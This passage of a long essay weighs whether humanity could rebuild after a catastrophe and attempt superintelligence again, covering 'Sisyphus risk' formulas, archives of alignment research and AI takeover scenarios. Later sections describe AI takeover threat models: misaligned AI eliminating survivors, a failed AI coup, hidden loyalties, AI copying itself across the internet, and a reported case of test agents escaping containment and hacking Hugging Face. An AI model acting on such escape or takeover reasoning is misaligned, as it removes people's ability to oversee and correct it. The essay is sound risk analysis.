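Values might also recover too late. In an April 2026 reply to OscarD, David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, described two ways temporary harm could become permanent. A damaged world might be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian regime that nobody could later remove. If people built AGI while their values were worse than usual, they might also pass those values on to it, and the AGI might keep them in force.

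How much this matters depends on when survivors build AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that a war makes people's values worse and that half of the remaining damage heals every fifty years. If survivors returned to advanced AI in thirty years, about two-thirds of the damage would remain. If they took 500 years, as Jehn thinks a world without any industrial countries might, only about a thousandth would remain. So a quick recovery, though it would save many lives, could be more dangerous for values. But memories of democracy and the rest of today's morals would fade too. After several thousand years, survivors might have lost both their fear and most of what was worth recovering.

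Tomasik focuses on the politics just before AGI arrives. He uses "compromise" to mean arrangements that give groups with different values more of what they each want than they could expect from fighting. MacAskill, discussing the United States and China, gives the example of a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race to superintelligence. It might do better to accept 80 per cent of the benefits for certain, because the benefits would be so large that the last fifth would add little. This works only if each side believes the other will keep its promise.

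Tomasik argues that catastrophes make such agreements harder to reach. Disasters disrupt societies and so make war more likely, and war makes governments develop technology fast, take risks to get it first and distrust one another. His main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States built them during the Second World War with more than 130,000 workers, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed during the Cold War. India, Pakistan and Israel developed theirs because of conflicts with their neighbours. He fears that governments in a similar race would build whatever AGI they could get to work, without taking time to include many people's values or to avoid creating machines that suffer. His guesses at how much worse this might make the future than a cautious approach would range from 10 per cent to 1,000 per cent, which mostly shows how uncertain he is.

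The nuclear examples show that hostility can start an arms race, but Tomasik acknowledges that disasters sometimes lead to cooperation instead. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, researchers reconciled two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp by giving them problems they had to solve together. MacAskill thinks a catastrophe might leave people somewhat wiser about dangerous technology, though he and OscarD expect this effect to be small. OscarD adds that states might instead become more suspicious of one another. Tomasik also considers whether survivors would be freer because they had less oil, since some political scientists think oil wealth helps dictators, though others have found the reverse. Overall, Tomasik thinks it is more common for one war to lead to another, as the First World War led to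 the Second.

His argument is strongest for catastrophes that leave industry intact. The imaginary war destroys the chip factories, and the states that eventually build AGI may have no quarrel with one another, or quarrels that nobody today could predict. A war that killed 500 million people but spared most data centres would be much less terrible, but the enemies could resume their race within a few years, while both sides were still mourning their dead and had good reason to distrust each other's promises.

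## Whether a second attempt at advanced AI would go better

Enemies who resumed a race to superintelligence after a war would be trying to build something neither had built before. The imaginary war over superintelligence also began before either state had built it, so the people who eventually rebuilt the data centres would be the first to face a working superintelligence. In a draft from late 2025, William MacAskill considers a later catastrophe, in which people build superintelligence, align it and survive, but a pandemic or a war then destroys their technology. Their descendants would have to go through the same danger again.

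The name Sisyphus risk comes from the king in Greek myth who must forever push a boulder up a hill because it always rolls back. MacAskill wrote the draft in about a day, with a lot of help from AI, and posted it to collect comments. Some of the objections he received are at least as important as his original figures.

He first defined a *catastrophic setback* as one that returns civilisation to the technology of at least a hundred years earlier. One reader proposed a better test, which is whether the catastrophe destroys every aligned superintelligence, however many years of progress are lost. Losing ten years could be enough to force people to repeat the danger if the aligned AI was only five years old, while losing a hundred would not be enough if people had lived with aligned AI for three centuries.

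### Passing through the danger twice

Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe during the first passage to safety, *q* the probability of a setback if humanity survives that passage, and *p*₂ the probability of an existential catastrophe during the second. For the second passage to end in disaster, humanity must survive the first, suffer a setback and then fail, so the probability is (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*₂. The total risk is therefore

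*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*₂.

The second term is the Sisyphus risk. The formula allows for only one setback and assumes that people always rebuild. If they never rebuilt, the setback would itself be an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill applies the formula to Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk, which is one in six, or about 17 per cent. If the second passage is as dangerous as the first and the chance of a setback is 10 per cent, the Sisyphus risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points. This raises the total existential risk to about 18.4 per cent.

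The decimal places aren't reliable. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers show only "the right order of magnitude". His figure also covers every cause of catastrophe over a fixed century, which is not quite the same as the risk of a single passage to safety. The proportion of risk added by a second passage doesn't depend on his figure. When both passages are equally dangerous, the second adds (1 − *p*)*q* of the original risk, which is never more than *q*.

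For particular dangers the effect can be much larger. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 0.1 per cent, since even a terrible war would probably leave survivors. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear war follows the safe arrival of superintelligence and destroys it, and a 10 per cent chance that the second attempt at advanced AI then fails. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the direct risk, making the total six times as large. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3.3 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of a pandemic causing such a setback, with the same chance that the second attempt fails, would add one percentage point. This reasoning adds little to the risk from climate change, because an aligned superintelligence would probably have solved it.

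MacAskill expects a second attempt at advanced AI to be more dangerous than the first. He thinks today's society is on course to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. Regression to the mean therefore suggests that a rebuilt society would handle it worse. If the first risk is 5 per cent, the second 20 per cent and the chance of a setback 10 per cent, the Sisyphus risk is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2 percentage points, which is nearly two-fifths of the first risk.

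### Repeated setbacks

A second civilisation could suffer a setback too, and so could a third. Let *E* be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, counting every attempt, and suppose that *p* and *q* are the same each time. On any attempt, humanity fails with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)*q* it survives but suffers a setback, which puts it back where it started, with the same eventual risk *E*. Otherwise it reaches lasting safety. So

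*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*.

Moving the terms in *E* to one side gives *E*[1 − (1 − *p*)*q*] = *p*, and therefore

*E* = *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

The expected number of attempts is 1/(1 − (1 − *p*)*q*), so the eventual risk is the risk of one attempt multiplied by that number.

| Risk of each attempt | Eventual risk if *q* is 10% | If *q* is 50% | If *q* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 34% |
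| 17% | 18.5% | 29% | 67% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |

With Ord's 17 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of a setback, allowing for endless attempts makes almost no difference, because a third attempt is so unlikely. But if setbacks nearly always follow success, humanity keeps trying until one attempt destroys it.

MacAskill also used the formula to compare reducing *p* with reducing *q*. Reducing *p* by one percentage point lowers the eventual risk (1 − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much as reducing *q* by one point, or about 6 times as much if *p* is 17 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent. This is because lowering *p* makes every attempt safer, while lowering *q* only makes extra attempts less likely. The comparison somewhat overstates the relative benefit of reducing *p*, because it assumes that whatever makes AI safer today will also make it safer for people who rebuild civilisation centuries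 later.

One reader suggested comparing proportional reductions instead, since doubling spending on alignment might remove a fraction of the risk rather than a fixed number of percentage points. That comparison leads to the same conclusion here. Halving *p* would cut the eventual risk from 18.5 to 9.4 per cent, while halving *q* would cut it only to 17.7 per cent.

### Whether a setback could follow success

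Many people expect *q* to be close to zero, because an aligned superintelligence should be able to prevent pandemics and wars. It could also block other threats, including those from misaligned AI, and police a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. The reference entry *time of perils* lists space settlements, which Bostrom also counted on, among the reasons danger might fall to a low level.

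MacAskill accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would happen quickly. Several states might control superintelligences and still distrust one another. AI could make it easy to design a deadly virus years before defences were in place everywhere. An arms race could also leave much larger nuclear arsenals than today's.

Space may not provide safety soon either. In a reply to a reader, MacAskill estimated that civilisation's energy use could double about 40 times before it outgrew the solar system. Even if it doubled every year, which would be extraordinarily fast, that would take about four decades, and until then a single war might reach every settlement.

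His most speculative route to a setback resembles the history behind *Dune*. After several frightening accidents, a popular movement bans advanced AI, while birth rates keep falling. By 2400 only a few hundred million people remain, and they can no longer run the industries that make computer chips. A forum user called simon 1 doubted the population decline, because groups with many children tend to replace groups with few. That seems right over several centuries, though the groups with the most children might also be the keenest on the ban.

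MacAskill sees this as a modest argument for putting one widely trusted coalition in charge of the most powerful AI, since fewer independent powers could then start a world war. He admits that a malevolent or incompetent coalition would be terrifying. simon 1 doubts the argument because rulers may treat their people better when they fear outside enemies, so a world government might face more civil unrest. Another reader points out that trying to create a single power could itself cause the catastrophe, because nuclear-armed rivals would have a reason to strike before the attempt succeeded, which is how the imaginary war started.

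If dangers persist after superintelligence, donors have some reason to save money for that period. But aligned AI might make the world so rich that today's savings would hardly matter, and a collapse would probably destroy them.

These arguments make it hard to defend a value of *q* near zero for the first few decades, but they give no reason to choose 10 per cent over 2 or 30 per cent. The choice matters because Sisyphus risk is proportional to *q*.

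### What a first success would prove

simon 1 also raised a deeper objection, which is about *p*₂. When someone says there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity, they may mean either of two things. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing tails on every toss. A coin that has either two heads or two tails also has a 50 per cent chance of landing tails on the first toss, if nobody knows which kind it is. But once it has landed heads, it will land heads every time.

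Attempts to align advanced AI may all have the same result, with people not yet knowing which. Perhaps enough training data makes any AI safe, or perhaps no method works on a superintelligence. In that case, if humanity survived the first attempt, it would have learned that alignment was possible, and a second attempt would add no risk of misalignment.

Suppose the first attempt carries a 10 per cent risk, as Ord estimates for AI, and the chance of a setback is 10 per cent. If the two attempts' risks are independent, the second adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9 percentage points, to the total risk. If instead there is a 90 per cent chance that alignment always works and a 10 per cent chance that it never does, the first attempt's risk is still 10 per cent, but the second adds nothing because nobody survives the first if alignment never works.

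Most people's beliefs probably fall between these extremes. If the true risk of each attempt is *r*, the chance of surviving one attempt and failing the next is (1 − *r*)*r*, which is zero when *r* is 0 or 1. The Sisyphus risk is the average of this chance over the values of *r* that someone thinks possible, multiplied by *q*.

| Belief about the risk of each attempt | First attempt | Second attempt, after one success | Sisyphus risk if *q* is 10% |
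|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| 80% chance that it is 2%, 20% chance that it is 42% | 10% | 7% | 0.6 points |
| 90% chance that it is 0%, 10% chance that it is 100% | 10% | 0% | 0 |

MacAskill agreed that the risk from misalignment should be lower the second time, but replied that people should focus on cases where they can make a difference. If alignment is certain to fail or certain to succeed, neither preventing setbacks nor working on alignment today makes a difference. So if the objection makes preventing setbacks less important, it should also make alignment research less important.

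That reply is about priorities and doesn't answer the objection to his estimate of the total risk. Another reader also disputed its point about priorities, arguing that if alignment is easy, the other dangers become the main threats to a good future, so preventing a pandemic or a war matters a lot.

The objection is also weaker for dangers other than misalignment. A century without an engineered plague is little evidence about the next century, which will have different laboratories and accidents. MacAskill thinks this makes pandemics more important relative to AI. The risk that a small group uses AI to take permanent power would also arise again, whatever happened the first time.

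Even for alignment, the coin analogy assumes that both societies have the same chance of success. A success would be evidence that the problem is easy, but also that the people who solved it were unusually careful or had unusually good methods. An easy problem would still be easy for their descendants, but those descendants might be less careful.

Some made-up figures show how much the second society's character could matter. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that alignment is so easy that any society would manage it. Otherwise it is hard, and a careful society fails one time in six, while a careless one fails two times in three. A careful society's first attempt then has a 5 per cent risk of failure. If it succeeds, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 30 per cent to about 26 per cent. The risk on a second attempt would then be about 4 per cent for a careful society and about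 18 per cent for a careless one, which is close to the 20 per cent in MacAskill's own example. So the character of the second society, including whether its values were worse, could easily outweigh the evidence from the first success that alignment is easy.

### When nobody succeeded the first time

The survivors of the imaginary war would have no such success to learn from. *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a short forum question, describes a similar case, in which designer superbugs bring down civilisation this decade and set AI back by many decades. The question is whether the collapse would have prevented a far greater catastrophe or only delayed it by about a century.

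If people rebuild after a war and their later attempt at advanced AI is exactly as dangerous, the war has only delayed the attempt. Suppose that a future with safe superintelligence is worth *V*, that a failed attempt leaves nothing of value, and that the risk of failure is 10 per cent. The future is then worth 0.9*V* before the attempt, and a war that only postpones the attempt leaves that value unchanged, apart from the deaths and every other danger that people must survive again. If the later attempt has a 20 per cent risk, the future after the war is worth 0.8*V*, a loss of 0.1*V*. If the same war comes after people have built superintelligence safely, they must make the attempt again, and the future falls from *V* to 0.8*V*, which is twice the loss. Preventing setbacks is therefore more valuable after a safe attempt than before it.

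A collapse before the first attempt at advanced AI might even help if it made the later attempt safer. Beckstead had heard an argument that a catastrophe might set back industry more than science and social progress, so people would be more mature and have had longer to prepare when they reached advanced AI.

Beckstead did not find this convincing. He thought it very hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead, because people can't tell which work will be needed or which work others will leave undone. Preparation becomes much easier as the technology gets closer. The qualities of the people and institutions in charge matter in almost any case, and he expected a catastrophe to damage those qualities.

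His point about early preparation was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Researchers have since studied AI systems that hold conversations and write software, and survivors who kept the results would know much more about alignment than anyone did then. But they would go a long time without computers, and that time would be much less useful for alignment because they would have no system to test their ideas on.

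### What survivors would know about alignment

MacAskill thinks a rebuilt society would lose nearly all of today's knowledge of alignment unless people made a special effort to save it. Most of that knowledge exists only in digital form. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away, so some may start losing data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep data longer, but their moving parts wear out or seize up. Data centres need cooling and constant maintenance.

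A surviving drive that held an old AI model might still be useless, because running the model would require compatible chips, an operating system and many other pieces of software, some of which work only after contacting a company's server. MacAskill considers it very unlikely that survivors could simply switch the old aligned AI back on. That is a separate question from whether some AI systems might keep running through the catastrophe.

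Alignment researchers also have tacit knowledge, such as which training methods failed and why. Gardening and carpentry would survive a catastrophe because millions of people can do them, but only a small community understands alignment. If 90 per cent of people died, perhaps a tenth of that community would remain, scattered and looking for food.

Several readers thought this too gloomy. People can copy a few gigabytes of papers to a new drive almost for free, and can copy them again before that drive fails. The most important ideas about how AI works might also fit into a small book, if its readers were willing to work out the details.

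Survivors would have strong reasons to look for such a book. Historians would want to understand a civilisation more advanced than their own, and investors would want to know which technologies had made people rich, and in what order. A rebuilt society that was close to advanced AI would also have engineers who could try to read old drives.

The strength of these replies depends on how long recovery takes. After thirty years, some drives would probably still work and some of the researchers would be alive. After the 500 years that Jehn thinks a world without any industrial countries might need, every unattended drive would have failed. Only papers that people had printed or kept copying would remain, and people couldn't keep copying files to new drives once factories stopped making them.

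People might not need to inherit knowledge of alignment if they could rediscover it. Some current alignment methods use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use much the same technique to make systems more capable, so anyone who reinvented capable AI would probably reinvent these methods too. But nobody knows whether the methods will work on a superintelligence. If they work only on weaker systems, rediscovering them could give people false confidence.

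Which knowledge survives also matters. One reader suggested that the worst case is to lose all knowledge of alignment but keep all knowledge of how to build powerful AI. Suppose a society starting without either would need 40 years to learn to build superintelligence and 50 years to learn to align it. For ten years, it could build a superintelligence that it could not control. If old books cut the time needed to learn to build one to 10 years but didn't help with alignment, this dangerous period would last 40 years. If the books instead cut the time needed for alignment to 30 years but didn't help with building, people would know how to align a superintelligence before they could build one.

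The worst case is plausible. Far more people know how to build AI systems than how to align them, and survivors would have a commercial reason to relearn how to build them. Evidence that their ancestors had built such machines would also attract investors earlier, so AI might advance even faster than it has this time.

The same reader then reconsidered, because much alignment research requires capable systems to experiment on. If a rebuilt society knew how to design AI but had few chips, it might spend decades running small systems and learning how they behaved while its factories slowly expanded. The inherited designs would then shorten the alignment work as well. This depends on the chip shortage lasting. A society that regained chip factories before it found the old designs could go straight from no AI to very powerful AI.

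### Archives and havens

Some effective altruists have proposed preserving alignment research on durable materials. The following estimates come from one such proposal, a self-described shallow investigation.

| Medium | Estimated lifetime | What readers would need |
|---|---|---|
| CDs | About 50 years | A working CD drive |
| Good paper, dry and sealed | 500 years or more | Nothing |
| DOTS, a very stable tape | 200 to 2,000 years or more | Nothing, if the tape holds printed pages |
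| Microsoft's Project Silica, which stores data in glass | 10,000 years or more | Very advanced equipment |

Paper looks like the best material for records if recovery takes a long time. Glass would outlast it, but people who could read the glass might already be close to building AI. Film is a compromise, because anyone with a good lens can read a page shrunk onto it. The software company GitHub has stored computer code in the Arctic on film meant to last 500 to 1,000 years. In 1945, James Conant considered preserving records on microfilm.

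Readers of the proposal suggested other ideas, including burying old phones loaded with copies of research forums and carving a summary on stone tablets. At about $10 a character, the price one reader found for gravestones, a 10,000-character summary would cost $100,000. Deciding what to include would be harder than paying for it, since researchers don't agree on which methods will work. The reader simon 1 thought someone should keep a record of each year's most important AI safety papers, which would be useful even without a collapse.

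The proposal also includes sending backup kits to people around the world, with small grants to hide them somewhere safe. It would also found havens where researchers could continue their work. A haven would need land that produced more food than its farmers ate, a list of researchers to evacuate, and strict rules about who else could join. The hope is that alignment theory would advance for generations while nobody could build AI.

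The havens would resemble the abbey in *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, with theorists in place of monks. They would be far more expensive than archives and less likely to work. Starving neighbours might ignore the rules about who could join, and theorists without computers could not test their theories. Archives don't depend on anyone behaving well for centuries, and they cost so little that even a small chance of success could justify them.

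Papers on alignment often describe the AI systems they are about, so an archive of them could also help people build such systems sooner. Its editors could leave out some of the technical detail to reduce this risk, but cutting too much would make the rest hard to understand.

### Whether people learn from warning shots

Survivors might be safer simply because they would be afraid. A collapse would be an enormous *warning shot*, which is a harmful event, short of the worst, that might prompt better preparation.

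Beckstead doubted that any such lesson could be worth the deaths, and he replies that people learn overly specific lessons. Advocates of better pandemic protection often cite the 1918 influenza. But it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons, and he sees no clear reason why a deadlier influenza would have done more.

MacAskill does not think the 1918 influenza pandemic made the world better prepared for Covid-19, and he is unsure whether a catastrophe would make later ones more or less likely. simon 1 disagrees, betting that earlier pandemics improved the response to Covid-19, and gives the speed of the vaccines as an example.

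Both could be right, because they compare different things. The Covid-19 vaccines drew on years of research into SARS and MERS, two related viruses whose outbreaks since 2002 had killed fewer than 2,000 people. Those outbreaks were recent and similar, and laboratories were still studying the viruses when Covid-19 appeared. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions, but that was a century earlier. This suggests that a warning is most useful when it is recent, when it closely resembles the next danger, and when the institutions that can act on it are still working. After a collapse and centuries of rebuilding, at least two of these conditions would not hold.

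It seems people would learn more from a small accident with AI itself. The White House began monitoring one such incident after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). In August, fifteen state attorneys general formally told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the break-in (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). This may help investigators, but it does not by itself change how anyone builds AI.

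After a pandemic that destroyed a world with aligned superintelligence, survivors might remember AI mainly as the technology that cured diseases and made everyone rich. They would fear viruses and might rush to rebuild AI. Survivors of the imaginary war would learn a lesson closer to the one they needed, because a race to build superintelligence caused the war. Even then, they might agree on limits before anyone started again, or they might conclude that their ancestors should have bombed the other side's data centres sooner.

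## Whether a catastrophe caused by AI leaves anyone free to rebuild

After a nuclear war or a plague, survivors can act on whatever lessons they have learned. The soot eventually settles or the epidemic ends, and nothing tries to stop them from starting again. After a disaster caused by AI, a hostile superintelligence could remain, look for the people it had missed and prevent them from rebuilding.

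In a passage that Beckstead quotes, Luke Muehlhauser warns that machine superintelligences "could intelligently seek out and neutralize humans" whom they correctly recognised as threats to their goals.

Even a few thousand surviving farmers could threaten a superintelligence, because their descendants might build a rival to it. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could take people apart for materials far more easily than it could watch them closely enough to catch every secret attempt at a competing AI. Survivors living under such an AI would be less safe once they regained industry.

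Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares present the current form of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they write that a rush to build smarter-than-human AI would most likely end with the AI using up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal and wiping out humanity in the process. The AI would need only a goal its makers didn't intend, not hatred of humans, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials.

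Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would use nearby resources first rather than leave people alone and mine asteroids, even though space holds far more resources than the Earth. He reasons that a faster start would let its probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of range. He roughly recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

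*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the website AISafety.info, applies this reasoning to people in remote places. Some participants in a forecasting tournament had objected that killing all but 5,000 people would be incredibly difficult. According to the answer, an AI might indeed ignore scattered survivors, at least until they began to rebuild civilisation. But its industry could keep growing until factories and power plants covered the land and their waste heat scorched whatever was left, which would turn near-extinction into extinction.

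Some people think humanity could recover from a failure to control AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments from podcast interviews. It compares Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people can manage the danger, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have before, and new techniques to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy says there would be no second chance, so people would need to keep the most complex software ever made free of bugs for a century or more.

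LeCun's historical examples all come from conflicts in which the defenders lived long enough to respond, but the dispute is about whether they would live that long in a catastrophe caused by AI. Yampolskiy's argument has the opposite weakness, because many failures of control are small. For example, people recovered from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Why an AI might spare people

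Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy, even for AI. A virus that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, twenty times the highest estimate of how many are needed to continue the species. But this is much less reassuring if the AI could attack again.

An AI able to kill everyone might choose not to. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of the people now alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25 per cent. The main reason to think many would live is that sparing them would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Even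 a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough.

An AI might have a slight motive to keep humans alive because of its training, or because of a deal with another powerful party, such as aliens who cared about human survival. Redwood Research puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85 per cent. It puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at 20 per cent, for example because competing AIs could not agree to slow down. Together these figures give a 68 per cent chance that slight concern would protect people from the AIs' industrial expansion. One reader replied that the chance of any concern was at most 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 reduces the 68 per cent to 12. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is little evidence for choosing between these estimates.

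Another argument for survival, made in *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, is that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because groups and species with conflicting goals have often coexisted. But they often coexisted because the weaker side could fight back, move away or offer something useful, and people have also wiped out many species that they hardly noticed.

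*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines what would protect people from a far stronger AI that did not care about them. It starts with a case in which people can punish the AI, then removes their advantages one at a time. In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but must compete with other AIs for what people produce. In the third it has no rivals, and in the fourth it also has no long-term stake in humanity. The second case offers some hope because an AI that wants people's output has a reason to keep them alive and working. But this protection would last only as long as people could produce something the AI could not make more cheaply for itself.

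### How long AI will need people

Cotra (2026) points out in *Self-sufficient AI* that an AI that killed everyone too early would also destroy itself, because nobody would be left to repair the power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could do all this, and keep making more copies of itself, after all humans had died. She thinks this will probably be possible within ten years, and perhaps within five.

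The journalist Timothy B. Lee is much more doubtful. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives AI less than a 10 per cent chance of becoming self-sufficient within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never doing so. His median date is fifty years away. He and Cotra disagree largely about robot hardware. Robots still handle objects clumsily, and Lee describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do.

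Long before AI can do without people, it might be able to run a society where people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because many small jobs need someone there in person, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole.

If an AI seized power during this period, it would have to keep many people alive. These people would not be free to rebuild for themselves, but they would have some bargaining power because they could refuse to repair the machines. An AI that misjudged how much it needed them might kill billions and then break down within a few years. Survivors in remote places would then be about as free to rebuild as survivors of a nuclear war.

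### A failed takeover

MacAskill's draft on Sisyphus risk describes a group of AIs that tries to seize control and fails, but does enormous damage first. The AIs might provoke nuclear strikes or destroy most of the electrical grid. In 2015, Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainians for several hours. A worldwide outage lasting months would stop water pumps, refrigerators and fuel deliveries, so hunger and disease might kill far more people than the fighting.

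The number of survivors would depend on how quickly people restored these services. Power would belong to whoever had defeated the AIs, probably governments and armies with some AI systems of their own. The survivors could rebuild as they could after a war, except that copies of the AI might remain. An AI could copy itself across the internet as computer viruses do, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A copy on an unpowered drive would do nothing until somebody plugged it in, which might happen when people searched old drives for alignment research.

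### People who misuse AI

In 2015, Beckstead thought deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction caused by misaligned AI, though he called this the most debatable of his comparisons. The aftermath of misuse would depend on what people used the AI to do. If terrorists used it to design a plague, the survivors would be in the same position as after any other plague, and the AI would not prevent them from rebuilding.

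A group that used AI to take power would be harder to recover from. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might take control from everyone, while an AGI that reliably obeys would give the people who command it more power than anyone has ever had. Forethought summarises three ways this could lead to a coup. Developers might make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, somebody might give the systems a hidden loyalty, or a small group might keep to itself the systems that are best at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

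After such a coup, nearly everyone might still be alive, with all of today's technology. They would need to rebuild self-government, and the usual ways of doing so might fail. Strikes achieve little when machines do the work, and robot soldiers would fire on a crowd if ordered to. Divisions among the rulers would offer some hope, especially in the early years before AI replaced the officials and engineers they depended on.

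### Kept alive like giant pandas

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence takes all power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* "as we have done with giant pandas". Humans would survive, perhaps for millions of years, but the AI would decide how many there were and where they lived. They might regain medicine and comfortable houses, but this would still be an existential catastrophe because they could not regain control of their future.

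Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house them in a shelter. It might instead scan their brains and run them as software, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. At the other extreme, Forethought suggests that an AI that cared about humanity to some degree might take over without violence, leave people a flourishing, sovereign society on Earth, and take the resources outside the solar system for itself.

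People could rebuild almost anything on a sovereign Earth. This outcome could preserve all the future lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate, but it would lose nearly all of those in his larger estimates, which include settlements in space. Someone who regards a few billion contented people as a good future may therefore find the outcome quite acceptable, while someone who adds up well-being across all reachable galaxies will consider it a disaster.

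*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2025 article by the philosopher Morgan Luck whose title suggests that domination by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad". Many religious people willingly accept the authority of an all-powerful God, and many citizens live well under governments they have no real power to change. But governments need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. People on an Earth ruled by an AI would depend entirely on its goodwill, and could do nothing if that goodwill changed.

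### Losing control without a disaster

People could also lose control gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people and institutions might hand more and more decisions to automated systems that seemed more capable or reliable. Each step could be reasonable, yet together they might weaken the institutions through which people question decisions and change course. For example, if a finance ministry let an AI draft the national budget for thirty years, parliament could still vote on each budget, but nobody in the ministry might know how to write an alternative.

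Everyone might survive this process, and many might become rich. They would hold formal power but have little influence in practice. There would be nothing to rebuild, and perhaps no single day on which anyone noticed the loss. However, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, writing for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), expects that loss of control could lead to extinction whether it came suddenly or slowly, and thinks this could be more likely than not.

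Sienicki and Sienicki count dependence on AI as existential only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A finance ministry, for example, could still train economists, run the old process alongside the new one for a few years and then switch the AI off. This would be much harder if every ministry, bank and army depended on the same systems, or if a country that switched them off would quickly fall behind its rivals.

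### The chance of avoiding permanent loss

A large AI catastrophe and a permanent loss can therefore occur separately. Sienicki and Sienicki recognise three kinds of permanent loss: human extinction, a collapse from which no viable civilisation can return, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. They use *Q* for the probability of avoiding all three, given that AI has caused a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. If *p* is the probability of such a catastrophe, the probability that one happens and permanent loss occurs is

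*p*(1 − *Q*).

The total risk also includes *g*, the probability of permanent loss without any such catastrophe, as in the gradual case:

total existential risk = *p*(1 − *Q*) + *g*.

They give no estimates, but made-up figures show how the formula works. If *p* is 10 per cent, *Q* is 80 per cent and *g* is 3 per cent, the total risk is 2 + 3, or 5 per cent. Someone who considered only sudden disasters would miss more than half of it.

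Two catastrophes that kill the same number of people can have very different values of *Q*. Suppose an AI-assisted war and an AI takeover each killed 90 per cent of humanity, and *Q* was 80 per cent after the war but 5 per cent after the takeover, because the AI was still in charge. The chance of permanent loss would be 20 per cent after the war and 95 per cent after the takeover, nearly five times as high.

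Survival alone is not enough for *Q*. Suppose survivors had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three losses. If the losses are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is about 73 per cent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 70 per cent, if no two losses ever occur together, to 90 per cent, if all three always do. A hostile AI might well cause more than one loss, since the power to rule survivors would also let it stop them from rebuilding.

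*Q* can fall even when the risk of catastrophe is falling too. In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, of which 8 points are recoverable and 2 are permanent. If a new safeguard removes 5 of the recoverable points and half a point of the permanent ones, 3 recoverable points and 1.5 permanent ones remain. *Q* then falls from 80 to 67 per cent, although both kinds of catastrophe have become less likely. Governments should therefore judge a safeguard by how much it reduces the total risk.

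### Whether surviving machines could help people rebuild

AI might also make recovery easier. A reader of MacAskill's draft pointed out that AI systems and robots cannot catch diseases and don't need farms, only mines and energy. A small number of systems could also preserve expert knowledge in nearly every field. The reader thought MacAskill's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a setback was too high, because a pandemic could cause one only if it came before robots were as capable as people.

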